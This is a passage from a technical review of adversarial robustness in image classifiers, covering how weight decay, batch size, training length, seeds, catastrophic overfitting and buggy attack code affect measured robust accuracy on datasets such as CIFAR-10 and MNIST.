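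The settings also interact. From 100 combinations, Zimmer and Karame selected one network with 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. Its learning rate was high, at 0.13, but its batch size was 1,024, so the ratio of learning rate to batch size, which earlier work had linked to sharpness, was about a sixth of the default.

### Training length

Few studies have measured how the decision boundary moves during ordinary training, and their results disagree. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (Mickisch, Assion and colleagues, 2020) tracked the average distance from inputs to the boundary over 40 epochs using DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly approximates the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. For a convolutional network on FashionMNIST, the average distance jumped after the first epoch,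 then declined and did not regain that peak. The decline began while test accuracy was still improving, so overfitting is not an obvious explanation. A network trained on MNIST showed a smaller decline. Mickisch and colleagues report the same trend for CIFAR-10 but did not publish the curves.

*Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) found the opposite later in training. It used DeepFool on 100 test images per network to compare the first epoch with practically no training errors to the last epoch (usually the 350th), for three architectures on each of seven datasets. The average DeepFool distance, divided by the Euclidean norm of the image, increased by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, so a few networks must have gained far more than the rest. Training length may not be the only cause, because the learning rate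 also dropped tenfold at two points.

The two studies mostly cover different phases of training, but this does not fully reconcile their results. Distances could shrink while a network learns the training set and grow afterwards, yet Mickisch and colleagues say that their trend continued with longer training.

Lyu and Li published whole robustness curves for one MNIST network saved after 38, 75, 107, 935 and 10,000 epochs. Training accuracy was 100% at all five points, and distances were measured in the Euclidean norm. On test images, the five curves were almost indistinguishable below a radius of 0.2. Above that radius, robust accuracy rose with each increase in training length up to 935 epochs, but going from 935 to 10,000 epochs added little or nothing at some radii. The close match below 0.2 is expected if few images have distances that small.

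In the same experiment, the smallest gap on the training set, adjusted for the size of the weights, grew 21-fold between 38 and 10,000 epochs. The distances grew much less, so the gap alone is a poor guide to them. Lyu and Li suggest that the Lipschitz constant also rose.

Their learning rate increased as the loss fell, which made the training unusually effective. After 10,000 epochs at a constant rate, the adjusted gap was less than a sixth as large, so training this way for the same number of epochs might have increased the distances less.

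### Robustness that appears very late

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) reported that networks become robust long after they have fitted the training data, and called this delayed robustness. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog, 2026) reproduced the effect under PGD at a radius of 0.06, but found that most of it disappeared under stronger attacks.

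One cause is rounding. Cross-entropy depends on the exponentials of the differences between logits, and these differences keep growing as training continues. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, once the correct class's logit exceeds all the others by more than about 103, the exponentials for the wrong classes round to exactly zero. The loss gradient is then also zero, so PGD has no direction to follow even if an adversarial example is close by. Van den Beemt and colleagues solved this by scaling down the logits before computing the loss, which does not move the decision boundary. With this correction, PGD reduced the robust accuracy of ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 for a million updates to practically zero.

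Adam caused a separate problem in networks trained with squared error. After many tiny gradients, the number Adam divides each update by also becomes tiny, so the updates grow too large and training becomes unstable. A variant that prevents this divisor from shrinking removed the delayed robustness on MNIST.

Some MNIST networks with unstable training remained partly robust even under the stronger attacks. van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have missed some adversarial examples, or that the instability switched off many units and left a simpler, more robust network. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) also reports delayed robustness on MNIST under AutoAttack, at a radius of 0.03. The results are compatible, because van den Beemt and colleagues found that the remaining accuracy fell as the radius grew. Very long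 training may therefore produce a real but small increase in distances on MNIST, which a test at a radius of 0.06 would only partly detect.

### Which effects have been measured at several radii

| Setting | Study | Radii |
|---|---|---|
| Prior variance | Blaas and Roberts | 0.1 only |
| Weight decay | Galloway and colleagues | many, up to 128/255, but probably with adversarial training |
| Learning rate, batch size, momentum, weight decay | Zimmer and Karame | 8/255 only |
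| Training length | Lyu and Li | whole curves in the Euclidean norm, from one run |
| Training length | Mickisch and colleagues; Papyan and colleagues | average distances instead of robust accuracy |
| Very long training | van den Beemt and colleagues | mainly 0.06, with some comparisons across radii |

Only the bands reported by Feng and colleagues give evidence about the learning rate at small radii against attackers who can see the whole network. These bands do not separate the effect of the learning rate from the effects of the other settings.

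## Hyperparameters and seeds in adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training shifts the drop in accuracy to larger attack radii, so runs can still differ at the reference radius. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network classifies about half of the images correctly under a strong attack. Changing the hyperparameters can move this accuracy by five percentage points or more, while changing the seed usually moves it by less than one, unless training breaks down in only some runs.

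### Weight decay

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) started by asking why plain adversarial training with early stopping had matched TRADES and nearly all other refinements in benchmarks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises a network for changing its prediction when an attacker alters the picture. The TRADES code also stopped early, so early stopping could not fully explain the result. The researchers compared the code and found that TRADES used a weight decay of 0.0002, while the newer version of plain adversarial training used 0.0005. There were also smaller differences in how the two programs generated attacks.

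They then varied the weight decay in two wide residual networks with 34 layers, WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20, the second of which is twice as wide. The radius was 8/255 in both training and testing, and the PGD attack used ten steps and five restarts.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0001 | 85.87 | 49.45 | 46.43 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14 | 52.08 | 48.72 |
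| WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07 | 56.60 | 52.19 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0001 | 86.21 | 49.74 | 47.58 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0002 | 86.73 | 51.39 | 49.03 |
| WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97 | 57.57 | 53.26 |

When Pang and colleagues raised the weight decay of an adversarially trained WRN-34-10 from 0.0001 to 0.0005, accuracy at radius 8/255 rose by 7.2 points under PGD and 5.8 under AutoAttack, but accuracy on unmodified images rose by only 0.2. The effect of weight decay was therefore larger at 8/255 than at radius zero, whereas Feng and colleagues found that the effect of settings on ordinarily trained networks had vanished by 8/255. The gap must close at some larger radius where both networks fail, but Pang and colleagues tested only one nonzero radius, so its size elsewhere is unknown.

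With a weight decay of 0.0005, the accuracy of WRN-34-10 falls by 29.5 points between radius zero and 8/255, an average of 3.7 points per 1/255. At that rate, a gap of 7.2 points means that the smallest adversarial changes are about 2/255 larger with the stronger weight decay, a quarter of the reference radius. Plots of the decision boundary around individual images also showed wider margins with the stronger weight decay.

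The effect was smaller for other forms of adversarial training. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 improved the AutoAttack score of TRADES by 2.3 to 3.8 points at 8/255, and the scores of two faster methods by 1.1 and 1.4 points.

Differences of this size matter because earlier papers used different weight decays. Pang and colleagues collected the settings of 21 methods for CIFAR-10 and found a weight decay of 0.0001 in four, 0.0002 in nine and 0.0005 in eight. Learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, batch sizes from 32 to 256 and training lengths from 30 to 300 epochs. A new method could easily have looked better than an old one because of its weight decay. This could still happen, because the differences between methods are small. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness for Free?*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with six kinds of adversarial training,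 and accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 44.8 to 49.1%, a smaller difference than weight decay alone made in WRN-34-10.

More weight decay is not always better. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Diverse-Structured Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, tried five values on DS-Net, a network that combines four types of building block and learns how much weight to give each. They trained and tested at a radius of 0.031, just under 8/255, and attacked with 20-step PGD:

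| Weight decay | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 82.50 | 48.28 |
| 0.0004 | 85.00 | 49.69 |
| 0.0005 | 85.39 | 54.14 |
| 0.0006 | 84.06 | 52.67 |
| 0.0007 | 83.75 | 49.69 |

DS-Net is more sensitive to weight decay than WRN-34-10. Its robust accuracy rises by 4.5 points when weight decay increases by a quarter, from 0.0004 to 0.0005, while WRN-34-10 needed a 2.5-fold increase for the same gain. DS-Net's clean accuracy also varies by 2.9 points, so checking it would have given some warning of a poor setting.

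### Batch size, learning rate and optimiser

Pang and colleagues kept the number of epochs at 110 and varied the batch size, first with a constant learning rate of 0.1 and then with a learning rate proportional to the batch size. For WRN-34-10, accuracy under PGD was as follows:

| Batch size | Learning rate 0.1 (%) | Proportional learning rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 54.69 | 54.86 (rate 0.05) |
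| 128 | 56.60 | same setting |
| 256 | 52.90 | 56.09 (rate 0.2) |
| 512 | 50.17 | 55.49 (rate 0.4) |

With a batch size of 512, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.4 increased robust accuracy by 5.3 points. The same change increased it by 2.7 points in a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy in WRN-34-10 stayed between 84.2 and 86.5% across all seven settings.

Part of the batch-size effect may come from weight decay. Each update shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. A batch size of 512 gives a quarter as many updates as 128, so at the same learning rate the weights shrink over the whole training as much as they would at 128 with a weight decay of 0.000125. Its score of 50.17% falls between the scores for weight decays of 0.0001 (49.45%) and 0.0002 (52.08%) in the first table. A batch size of 256 corresponds to a weight decay of 0.00025, and its score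 of 52.90% also fits. The explanation is incomplete, because fewer updates also mean less learning from the gradients, and the batch size of 64 fits less well.

The choice of optimiser had a similar effect. On ResNet-18, ordinary gradient descent with momentum reached 53.6% accuracy under PGD, Adam 48.9% and AdamW 46.6%. Du and colleagues saw a larger gap for DS-Net, with 54.1% for gradient descent and between 37 and 41% for Adam and three other optimisers. These comparisons probably exaggerate the disadvantage of Adam and AdamW. Pang and colleagues used one initial learning rate, 0.0001, for both. If they kept the default weight decay of 0.0005, it had almost no effect with AdamW, shrinking the weights by one part in 20 million per update, compared with one part in 20,000 with gradient descent.

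Gradually raising the training radius, or gradually raising the learning rate over the first 10 to 20 epochs, changed ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD by at most 0.3 points.

### Could seeds explain these differences?

Pang and colleagues report one score per setting, without the spread between seeds. Du and colleagues trained ten architectures on CIFAR-10 with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of accuracy under PGD ranged from 0.10 to 0.41 points across architectures. For WRN-34-10 it was 0.29, so the difference between two runs that differ only in seed has a standard deviation of about 0.41. The 7.2-point effect of weight decay is 17 times as large, so seed variation cannot explain it.

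Smaller effects are less certain. Label smoothing, which trains a network to give the correct class slightly less than 100% probability, raised ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by at most 0.7 points, from 48.51% to 49.24%. Pang and colleagues recommend moderate label smoothing, and the gain recurred in a second architecture, but seeds alone could make a single pair of runs differ by that much.

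Seeds have far less influence here than in the ordinarily trained networks of Le and Cao, where certified accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 29 points. Both sets of tests used a radius on the slope of the curve, so the difference must come from the distances or from how each group measured them. With a slope of 3.7 points per level, a spread of 0.3 points corresponds to a shift in distances of less than a tenth of a level, or about 1% of the reference radius. The corresponding shift in Le and Cao's MNIST networks was about 12%, although verifier time-outs may have inflated it. A plausible reason is that adversarial training penalises every training example that an attacker can cause to be misclassified within the radius, while ordinary training has no such penalty and so leaves the distances more to chance.

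### Robust overfitting

Longer training can reduce robust accuracy on test images even while improving it on the training set. Rice, Wong and Kolter studied this effect, called robust overfitting, in 2020 by training for 200 epochs and cutting the learning rate after epochs 100 and 150. They recommended early stopping, which keeps the network from the epoch with the highest accuracy under PGD on images held back from training. Robust accuracy tends to peak soon after the first learning rate cut, so Du and colleagues kept their networks from one epoch after that cut. When they held back 1,000 training images to choose the stopping point, the result agreed with this rule.

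Training for too long can greatly reduce robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained for 200 epochs on FGSM examples with added noise reached a robust accuracy of 48.5 ± 0.3% at 8/255 at its best epoch but ended at 36.6 ± 0.3% (mean ± standard deviation over three seeds). Over the same period, clean accuracy rose from 80.8% to 83.2%. A 30-epoch schedule gave 48.1 ± 0.1% robust accuracy without early stopping. The extra training therefore lowered robust accuracy by about 12 points in every run, while the spread between seeds stayed the same.

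The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images depends on the training method. In the ResNet-18s of Zhang and colleagues, it was 25 percentage points for plain adversarial training with PGD and 8 to 17 points for the five variants that also penalise differences between the outputs for a clean image and its attacked version. Zhang and colleagues argue that such penalties can make the training objective smoother. The variant with the smallest gap also had the lowest clean accuracy, 74%, so it had fitted the data less closely overall.

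Pang and colleagues found that networks trained with less weight decay were less robust, and training for too long does not seem to explain the difference. These networks learned faster at first but began to overfit earlier, so overlong training could have hurt them more. However, Pang and colleagues reported each network at its best epoch. The networks with less weight decay were also still less robust when the learning rate was cut just before overfitting set in, after epochs 40 and 45 instead of 100 and 105.

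### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training perturbs the training examples with FGSM, which avoids most of the computation PGD requires, and it works well at small radii. Above a critical radius, however, the network abruptly loses all its accuracy under PGD but stays robust to FGSM, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. The loss around each image has become so curved that FGSM overshoots the misclassified points that PGD still finds.

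The table gives robust accuracy (%) for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the same radius in training and testing. The test attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The figures are means and standard deviations over three seeds.

| Radius | Trained with FGSM | FGSM from a random start | Two-step PGD | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 79.35 ± 0.06 | 78.64 ± 0.08 | 79.55 ± 0.15 | 79.47 ± 0.13 |
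| 4/255 | 67.11 ± 0.09 | 66.12 ± 0.22 | 67.62 ± 0.03 | 68.29 ± 0.24 |
| 6/255 | 56.33 ± 0.41 | 54.87 ± 0.22 | 57.39 ± 0.13 | 58.85 ± 0.18 |
| 8/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 46.08 ± 0.18 | 49.58 ± 0.08 | 51.33 ± 0.31 |
| 10/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 43.30 ± 0.11 | 45.02 ± 0.49 |
| 12/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 38.13 ± 0.15 | 39.93 ± 0.50 |
| 14/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 22.89 ± 15.26 | 36.02 ± 0.67 |
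| 16/255 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 9.60 ± 13.37 | 32.22 ± 0.64 |

The collapse does not show up in clean accuracy. The networks trained with FGSM at 8/255 classified 86.4% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 80.7% for those trained with ten-step PGD at the same radius.

For two-step PGD, the standard deviation jumps from 0.15 points at 12/255 to 15.26 at 14/255 because some seeds collapse and others do not. The mean and standard deviation are enough to roughly reconstruct the three scores. The standard deviation of three non-negative scores is at most √2 times their mean (if one divides by the number of runs), and it reaches that limit only if two of the scores are zero. At 16/255, it is 1.39 times the mean. Scores of 28.5, 0.1 and 0.1% would produce this ratio, so one run survived and two collapsed. At 14/255, the figures fit two runs at about 34% and one at about 1%.

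Robust accuracy varies most across seeds when half the runs collapse, and very little when all or none do. With plain FGSM training, no runs collapse at 6/255 and all of them do at 8/255, so the results vary little at either radius. They might well have varied more at a radius in between. In a wider network, WRN-28-10, the results already varied widely at 6/255. The FGSM-trained runs averaged 38.69 ± 26.54%, which is consistent with two runs at about 57% and one at about 1%.

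A larger radius can therefore make results vary more, by a factor of about 100 for two-step PGD. Ten-step PGD never collapsed in these experiments, but its spread in the table also rises, from 0.13 points at 2/255 to about 0.65 at the two largest radii. A standard deviation from three runs is very uncertain. The spread also rose on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, from 0.14 points at 2/255 to 0.53 at 12/255, but it did not rise on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and it showed no clear trend for WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10.

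### The radius in training and the radius in testing

In the table, both radii change together, so it cannot show which of them increases the spread. Another one-step method makes it possible to separate them. "Free" adversarial training saves time by using the same gradient computation to update the weights and to construct the next attack. ResNet-18s trained this way on CIFAR-10, again with three seeds, gave these results:

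| Training radius | Test radius | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8/255 | 46.03 ± 0.36 |
| 12/255 | 8/255 | 32.40 ± 22.91 |
| 12/255 | 12/255 | 22.99 ± 16.26 |

Raising the training radius to 12/255 made the results unstable. With the test radius held at 8/255, the standard deviation rose from 0.36 to 22.91 points. The last two rows describe the same three networks, two of which evidently stayed robust while the third collapsed. Testing them at the larger radius partly hid the instability, reducing the standard deviation to 16.26 points, because the two robust networks scored lower there and the collapsed one could not fall below zero.

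The training and test radii also need not be equal in a method that trains stably. GradAlign prevents the collapse by adding a penalty that keeps the loss gradient pointing in a similar direction throughout the training radius. At a test radius of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 48.1% with a training radius of 8/255, 50.6% with 12/255 and 46.7% with 16/255. Clean accuracy fell from 81.9% to 73.3% and then 61.3% as the training radius grew. The training radius is therefore another hyperparameter, and a report that gives only the test radius omits it.

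### Why large training radii are hard to optimise

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, explain why training becomes less reliable as its radius grows. Their simplest example has one weight θ, one input x = 1 and the loss log(1 + exp(θx)). An attacker who can change x by ε raises the loss by moving x to 1 + ε if θ is positive and to 1 − ε if θ is negative. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is x/2, so it jumps there:

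slope just below zero = (1 − ε)/2

slope just above zero = (1 + ε)/2

Without an attacker, the two slopes are equal and the loss is smooth. With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. The loss then has a kink, but gradient descent still moves towards negative θ, where the classifier is correct. With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, so the loss has its minimum at θ = 0, where the output doesn't depend on the input. Liu and colleagues prove that the same happens to any linear classifier once the training radius is large enough.

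For deep networks, they derive a bound on how much the gradient of the training loss can differ between two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂:

‖∇L(θ₁) − ∇L(θ₂)‖ ≤ A ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB

The constants A and B describe how fast the gradient changes with the weights and with the input. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second does not, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the worst attack to a very different altered picture. The gradient can therefore change abruptly even when the optimiser takes small steps, and the possible size of these changes grows in proportion to the training radius.

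Their measurements agree with this account. They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with radii of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. At larger radii, gradients were smaller during the first 2,000 updates, so the weights moved away from their initial values more slowly. Gradients were larger over the last 2,000 updates, which suggests that the weights were still oscillating instead of converging. The loss also curved more sharply around the final weights.

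A large training radius makes the learning rate more critical. On MNIST, with a training radius of 0.4, Liu and colleagues tried five learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.001. Raising the radius gradually from zero to 0.4 gave good results over a wider range of learning rates than using 0.4 throughout. On CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues had found almost no benefit from a similar warm-up at 8/255, perhaps because their learning rate already suited that radius.

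Liu and colleagues' MNIST runs varied more than their CIFAR-10 runs. With a constant training radius, the error under an automatically tuned PGD attack was 15.18 ± 1.55% on MNIST at a radius of 0.4 and 57.26 ± 0.13% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The MNIST network was much smaller, so its size may have contributed to the variation as well as the radius. Liu and colleagues note that in small networks a large training radius can switch off every unit in a layer, so that the network produces the same output for every image.

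With some seeds, training can produce a classifier that gives every input the same label, while with others it proceeds normally. WRN-28-10s trained with GradAlign on SVHN at 6/255 had a clean accuracy of 68.4 ± 34.5% over three seeds, which is consistent with two runs at about 93% and one at about 20%. At 10/255 and 12/255, all three runs scored about 19%, close to the accuracy of a constant classifier on SVHN. Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this failure is obvious from clean accuracy.

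### Variation between training sets

Even when training succeeds, the training radius affects how much a network's predictions depend on its training data. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, divided training sets into halves, trained a network on each half and compared the predicted probabilities for unmodified test pictures. If f(x) is the vector of predicted probabilities and y the correct answer, written as a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

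E‖y − f(x)‖² = ‖y − E f(x)‖² + E‖f(x) − E f(x)‖²

Bias is the error of the average prediction over many training sets, and variance measures how far individual networks' predictions depart from that average.

Yu and colleagues trained WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with radii from 0 to 20/255. The bias rose steadily with the radius, but the variance rose to a peak and then fell. The peak was near the radius where the network could no longer fit all the attacked training examples, defined as a robust training error above 2%. They found the same pattern on CIFAR-100, on ten ImageNet classes, and in logistic regression on artificial data with 100 examples in 100 dimensions. Early stopping reduced the variance and moved its peak to a smaller radius, again near where the training error began to rise.

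Yu and colleagues interpret a larger training radius as making the task harder to fit, much as a narrower network would. Earlier work on ordinary training had found a similar peak in variance when the network was just wide enough to fit the training set.

Their variance measures how much predictions on individual, unmodified images differ between networks trained on different data, which is not the same as the spread of robust accuracy between seeds. If two networks make the same number of mistakes but not the same mistakes, the variance is high even though their scores are identical, as Jordan found for ordinary accuracy. In the catastrophic overfitting experiments, the standard deviation between seeds showed no sign of a peak at an intermediate radius for ten-step PGD on CIFAR-10, and was highest at the two largest training radii. But three seeds per radius could easily miss a peak. A direct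 test would need many seeds at each training radius, all attacked at the same test radius.

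## Errors from the attack and from the test sample

The measured robustness of a single trained network can be wrong because the attack may miss changes that would fool it and the test images are only a sample. Either error can make equally robust networks look different.

### How a weak attack creates a false spread

A weak attack overestimates distances, which shifts the measured robustness curve towards larger radii. Scionis and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from a standard evaluation whether a high score comes from a strong defence or a weak attack.

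The invented network from earlier has S(ε) = 0.95 exp(−(ε/1.5)²). If an attack finds only changes three times as large as the smallest ones that cause an error, the measured curve is S(ε/3). At a radius of 4 levels, the measured accuracy is then 43%, although the true accuracy is 0.1%. If the runs differ by a common factor with a standard deviation of 15%, the true spread at that radius is 0.2 points and the measured spread is about 10. The measured spread is larger because the measured curve is still falling at 4 levels, where the true curve is already close to zero.

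The attack may also work better on some runs than on others. If the true distances and the attack's overestimate each vary by 15% between runs, independently of each other, the measured distances vary by √(0.15² + 0.15²), or 21%, and the spread rises to about 14 points. Variation in the overestimate would produce a spread even if all runs had the same true distances.

### The evaluations that Feng and colleagues corrected

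Feng and colleagues found such errors in the published code of earlier papers on Bayesian networks. Two of the papers, by Carbone, Bortolussi and others (2020 and 2022), had reported that Bayesian networks kept nearly all their accuracy on MNIST under attack. Feng and colleagues repeated the tests with corrected attacks, using a radius of 0.3:

| Inference method | Attack | Reported accuracy (%) | Corrected accuracy (%) |
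|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | FGSM | 96.0 | 11.62 ± 2.49 |
| HMC | PGD | 97.0 | 2.19 ± 0.12 |
| PSVI | FGSM | 93.6 | 51.45 ± 3.70 |
| PSVI | PGD | 93.8 | 0.07 ± 0.05 |

The reported figures already contained a warning, because accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack.

One cause was applying softmax twice. This function turns logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all the exponentials. Attack programs usually expect logits and apply softmax themselves, but a Bayesian network averages probabilities, so its output has already been through softmax. With ten classes, a network that is certain of the correct class then appears to give it a probability of e/(e + 9), or 23%, and one that is certain of a wrong class appears to give the correct class 8.5%. The cross-entropy loss can rise by only 1 between these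 extremes, whereas it normally has no upper limit. Feng and colleagues found this error in all the code they examined and say that it weakens the attack.

The code also averaged the sampled networks' loss gradients instead of attacking their averaged prediction. With two classes, let p be the probability that one sampled network gives the correct class. Averaging the gradients gives that network a weight proportional to 1 − p, while attacking the averaged prediction gives it a weight proportional to p(1 − p). Suppose three sampled networks have p = 0.9, 0.9 and 0.001. Their average is 0.60, so the averaged prediction is still correct. Averaging the gradients puts 83% of the weight on the third network, which the attack has already fooled, while attacking the averaged prediction puts more than 99% on the other two.

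Finally, the logits were so large that the computed gradient was zero for many images, as in van den Beemt and colleagues' very long training runs. Feng and colleagues divided the logits by 100 when computing the attack, then tested the altered images on the original network.

The code of Jiaru Zhang and colleagues (2021), who proposed a penalty to make Bayesian networks more robust, had other faults. It attacked a single randomly drawn network, and its PGD step size was at least 10,000, although pixel values run from 0 to 1. Every step therefore ended at the edge of the radius. With the original code, accuracy under PGD was 11.38 ± 0.57% at radius 0.16 and 3.64 ± 0.38% at radius 0.3. The corrected figures are 4.22 ± 0.11% and 0.04 ± 0.01%. Besides inflating the accuracies, the faulty attack inflated the ± values by a factor of 5 at the smaller radius and 38 at the larger one.

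Smith and Gal (2018) reported that a dropout network's uncertainty could reveal adversarial pictures of cats and dogs. Their code normalised clean, noisy and attacked pictures using each group's own statistics, which may have made the groups distinguishable. It also clipped noisy pictures to the range from 0 to 1, although their pixel values went up to 255, which made them nearly identical. Feng and colleagues corrected these errors and found no remaining evidence of successful detection.

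### What a larger radius can reveal

Feng and colleagues recommend raising the radius to see whether the attack can break the network. Above a radius of 0.5, an attack can turn every picture the same grey, so true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, about 10% for ten equally common classes. A much higher score means the attack has failed. They then advise looking for vanishing gradients and attacking an ordinary network that uses one fixed sample of the weights.

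An attack can pass this test and still give a wrong score at a small radius. At a large radius, there are so many harmful changes that even a poor search finds one. Suppose an attack on the invented network overestimates every distance by 50%. It correctly measures 0% accuracy at 8 levels, but at 1 level it measures 78% when the true accuracy is 61%.

In the code of Jiaru Zhang and colleagues, for example, the error under PGD was 3.6 points at radius 0.3 and 7.2 points at radius 0.16. Someone who checked only the larger radius would have seen an accuracy below 4% and might have concluded that the attack worked.

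### Steps, restarts and the choice of attack

The number of steps matters most for adversarially trained networks. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded the step at which each image first fooled a network during a 20-step PGD attack. Failures were concentrated at the first step for networks with ordinary training, but spread over many steps for networks adversarially trained at the radius used in the attack.

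For an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) reports that accuracy falls from 65.5% to 43.2% as the number of PGD steps rises to seven. The last two steps together account for only 0.65 points of this drop. Using far more steps may add little, since *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) found only a marginal drop between 100 and 1,000 steps.

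The choice of attack can matter more. In *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2021) ran nine attacks on CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. The accuracy of a network trained with TRADES ranged from 53.1% under AutoAttack to 59.7% under RayS, which uses only the predicted class. These gaps differ between networks, so a weaker attack can reverse a ranking. For example, a network trained with MART scored slightly higher than one trained with RST under PGD (63.5% against 63.2%) but lower under AutoAttack (56.7% against 60.1%).

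AutoAttack also overestimated the robustness of one of the eight adversarially trained networks in their main comparison. Its score for that network was 8.5 points higher than the share of pictures that survived all nine attacks. For the other seven networks, its score was within 0.05 points of that share.

Many evaluations restart an attack from several random points and count an image as robust only if every attempt fails. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes the benefit of restarting as marginal. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts per image made attacks more successful but did not change which of two network designs was more vulnerable.

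Extra restarts greatly lowered the measured robust accuracy of one defence that Croce and colleagues examined. The reported figure was 52.4%, which AutoAttack lowered to 18.5%. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered it further, to 7.4%. Square Attack had already done much better than the gradient-based attacks on this network, which suggests that the gradients were misleading. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points.

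Restarts cause a different problem for networks with random predictions, including Bayesian ones. If such a network gets a picture wrong 1% of the time without any attack, it has a 63% chance of getting it wrong at least once in 100 attempts. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* avoids this by using the same fixed set of random draws for each attack.

### The attack's own seed

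Most attacks start from a random point, so they have a seed too, but its effect is usually tiny. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four seeds on each of four networks, and the standard deviation of robust accuracy was at most 0.018 percentage points, or about two images in 10,000.

Wu and colleagues repeated each evaluation three times and describe the differences as mostly around 0.1 points. These evaluations include tests of their own defence, which adds random noise. Without that defence, their figures are at most 0.04 for PGD and 0.02 for AutoAttack. They call these figures variances. If they are, the standard deviations are at most 0.2 and 0.14 points, which is still small.

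An attack's random start has a small effect on the score because few pictures are borderline. If a picture survives the attack with probability q, it adds q(1 − q)/n² to the variance of a score on n pictures, which is zero when q is 0 or 1. If 100 of 10,000 pictures have q = 0.5 and the rest always give the same result, the standard deviation of the score is 0.05 percentage points. The standard deviation can be larger for an attack that relies on random search. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, *Square Attack* (2019) reports standard deviations over ten seeds of 0.1 points in the maximum norm and 1.4 points in the Euclidean norm.

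Close agreement between attack seeds shows that an attack reproduces its own result, but a faulty attack can do that too.

The training seed affects measured robustness more than the attack's seed does. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), the standard deviation over four trainings of a CIFAR-10 network at radius 0.03 was 0.61 points for one method and 0.74 for another. Both are more than thirty times the largest figure that Croce and colleagues found for AutoAttack's seed.

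### Evaluation and training variance in randomised smoothing

Certified accuracy can also have a random part. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies them all and returns the most frequent class. If that class has probability p_A under noise with standard deviation σ, the prediction cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.64. The program estimates p_A from a finite number of noisy copies and uses a cautious lower limit, so a new set of copies gives a slightly different R.

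Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) tested how much this matters, using a variant in which the noise level depends on the picture. They evaluated one CIFAR-10 network seven times and found the variation negligible, though they show it only in a plot. Then they trained several networks at each of three base noise levels. The standard deviation of accuracy on unmodified pictures, in percentage points, was:

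| Dataset | Runs per noise level | σ = 0.12 | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 1.86 |
| MNIST | 8 | 0.036 | 0.042 | 0.044 |

Both rows measure training variance. The seven repeated evaluations used σ = 0.50, where training varied most, so nearly all the variation on CIFAR-10 at that level came from training.

Súkeník and colleagues also observed that the curves for different CIFAR-10 trainings varied most at radius zero and seemed less scattered at large certified radii. The distance account predicts the narrowing at large radii. However, the variation would not be largest at zero if the networks' distances differed only by a common factor, so they must have differed in another way, such as by a shift.

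### Sampling error

A test set is a sample from all the pictures one might have used. Let X be 1 if the network survives the attack on a randomly chosen picture and 0 if it does not, and let p be the probability of survival. Since X² equals X, the variance of X is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging over n independently chosen pictures divides the variance by n, so the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

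| Robust accuracy | 100 pictures | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 points | 1.6 points | 0.5 points |
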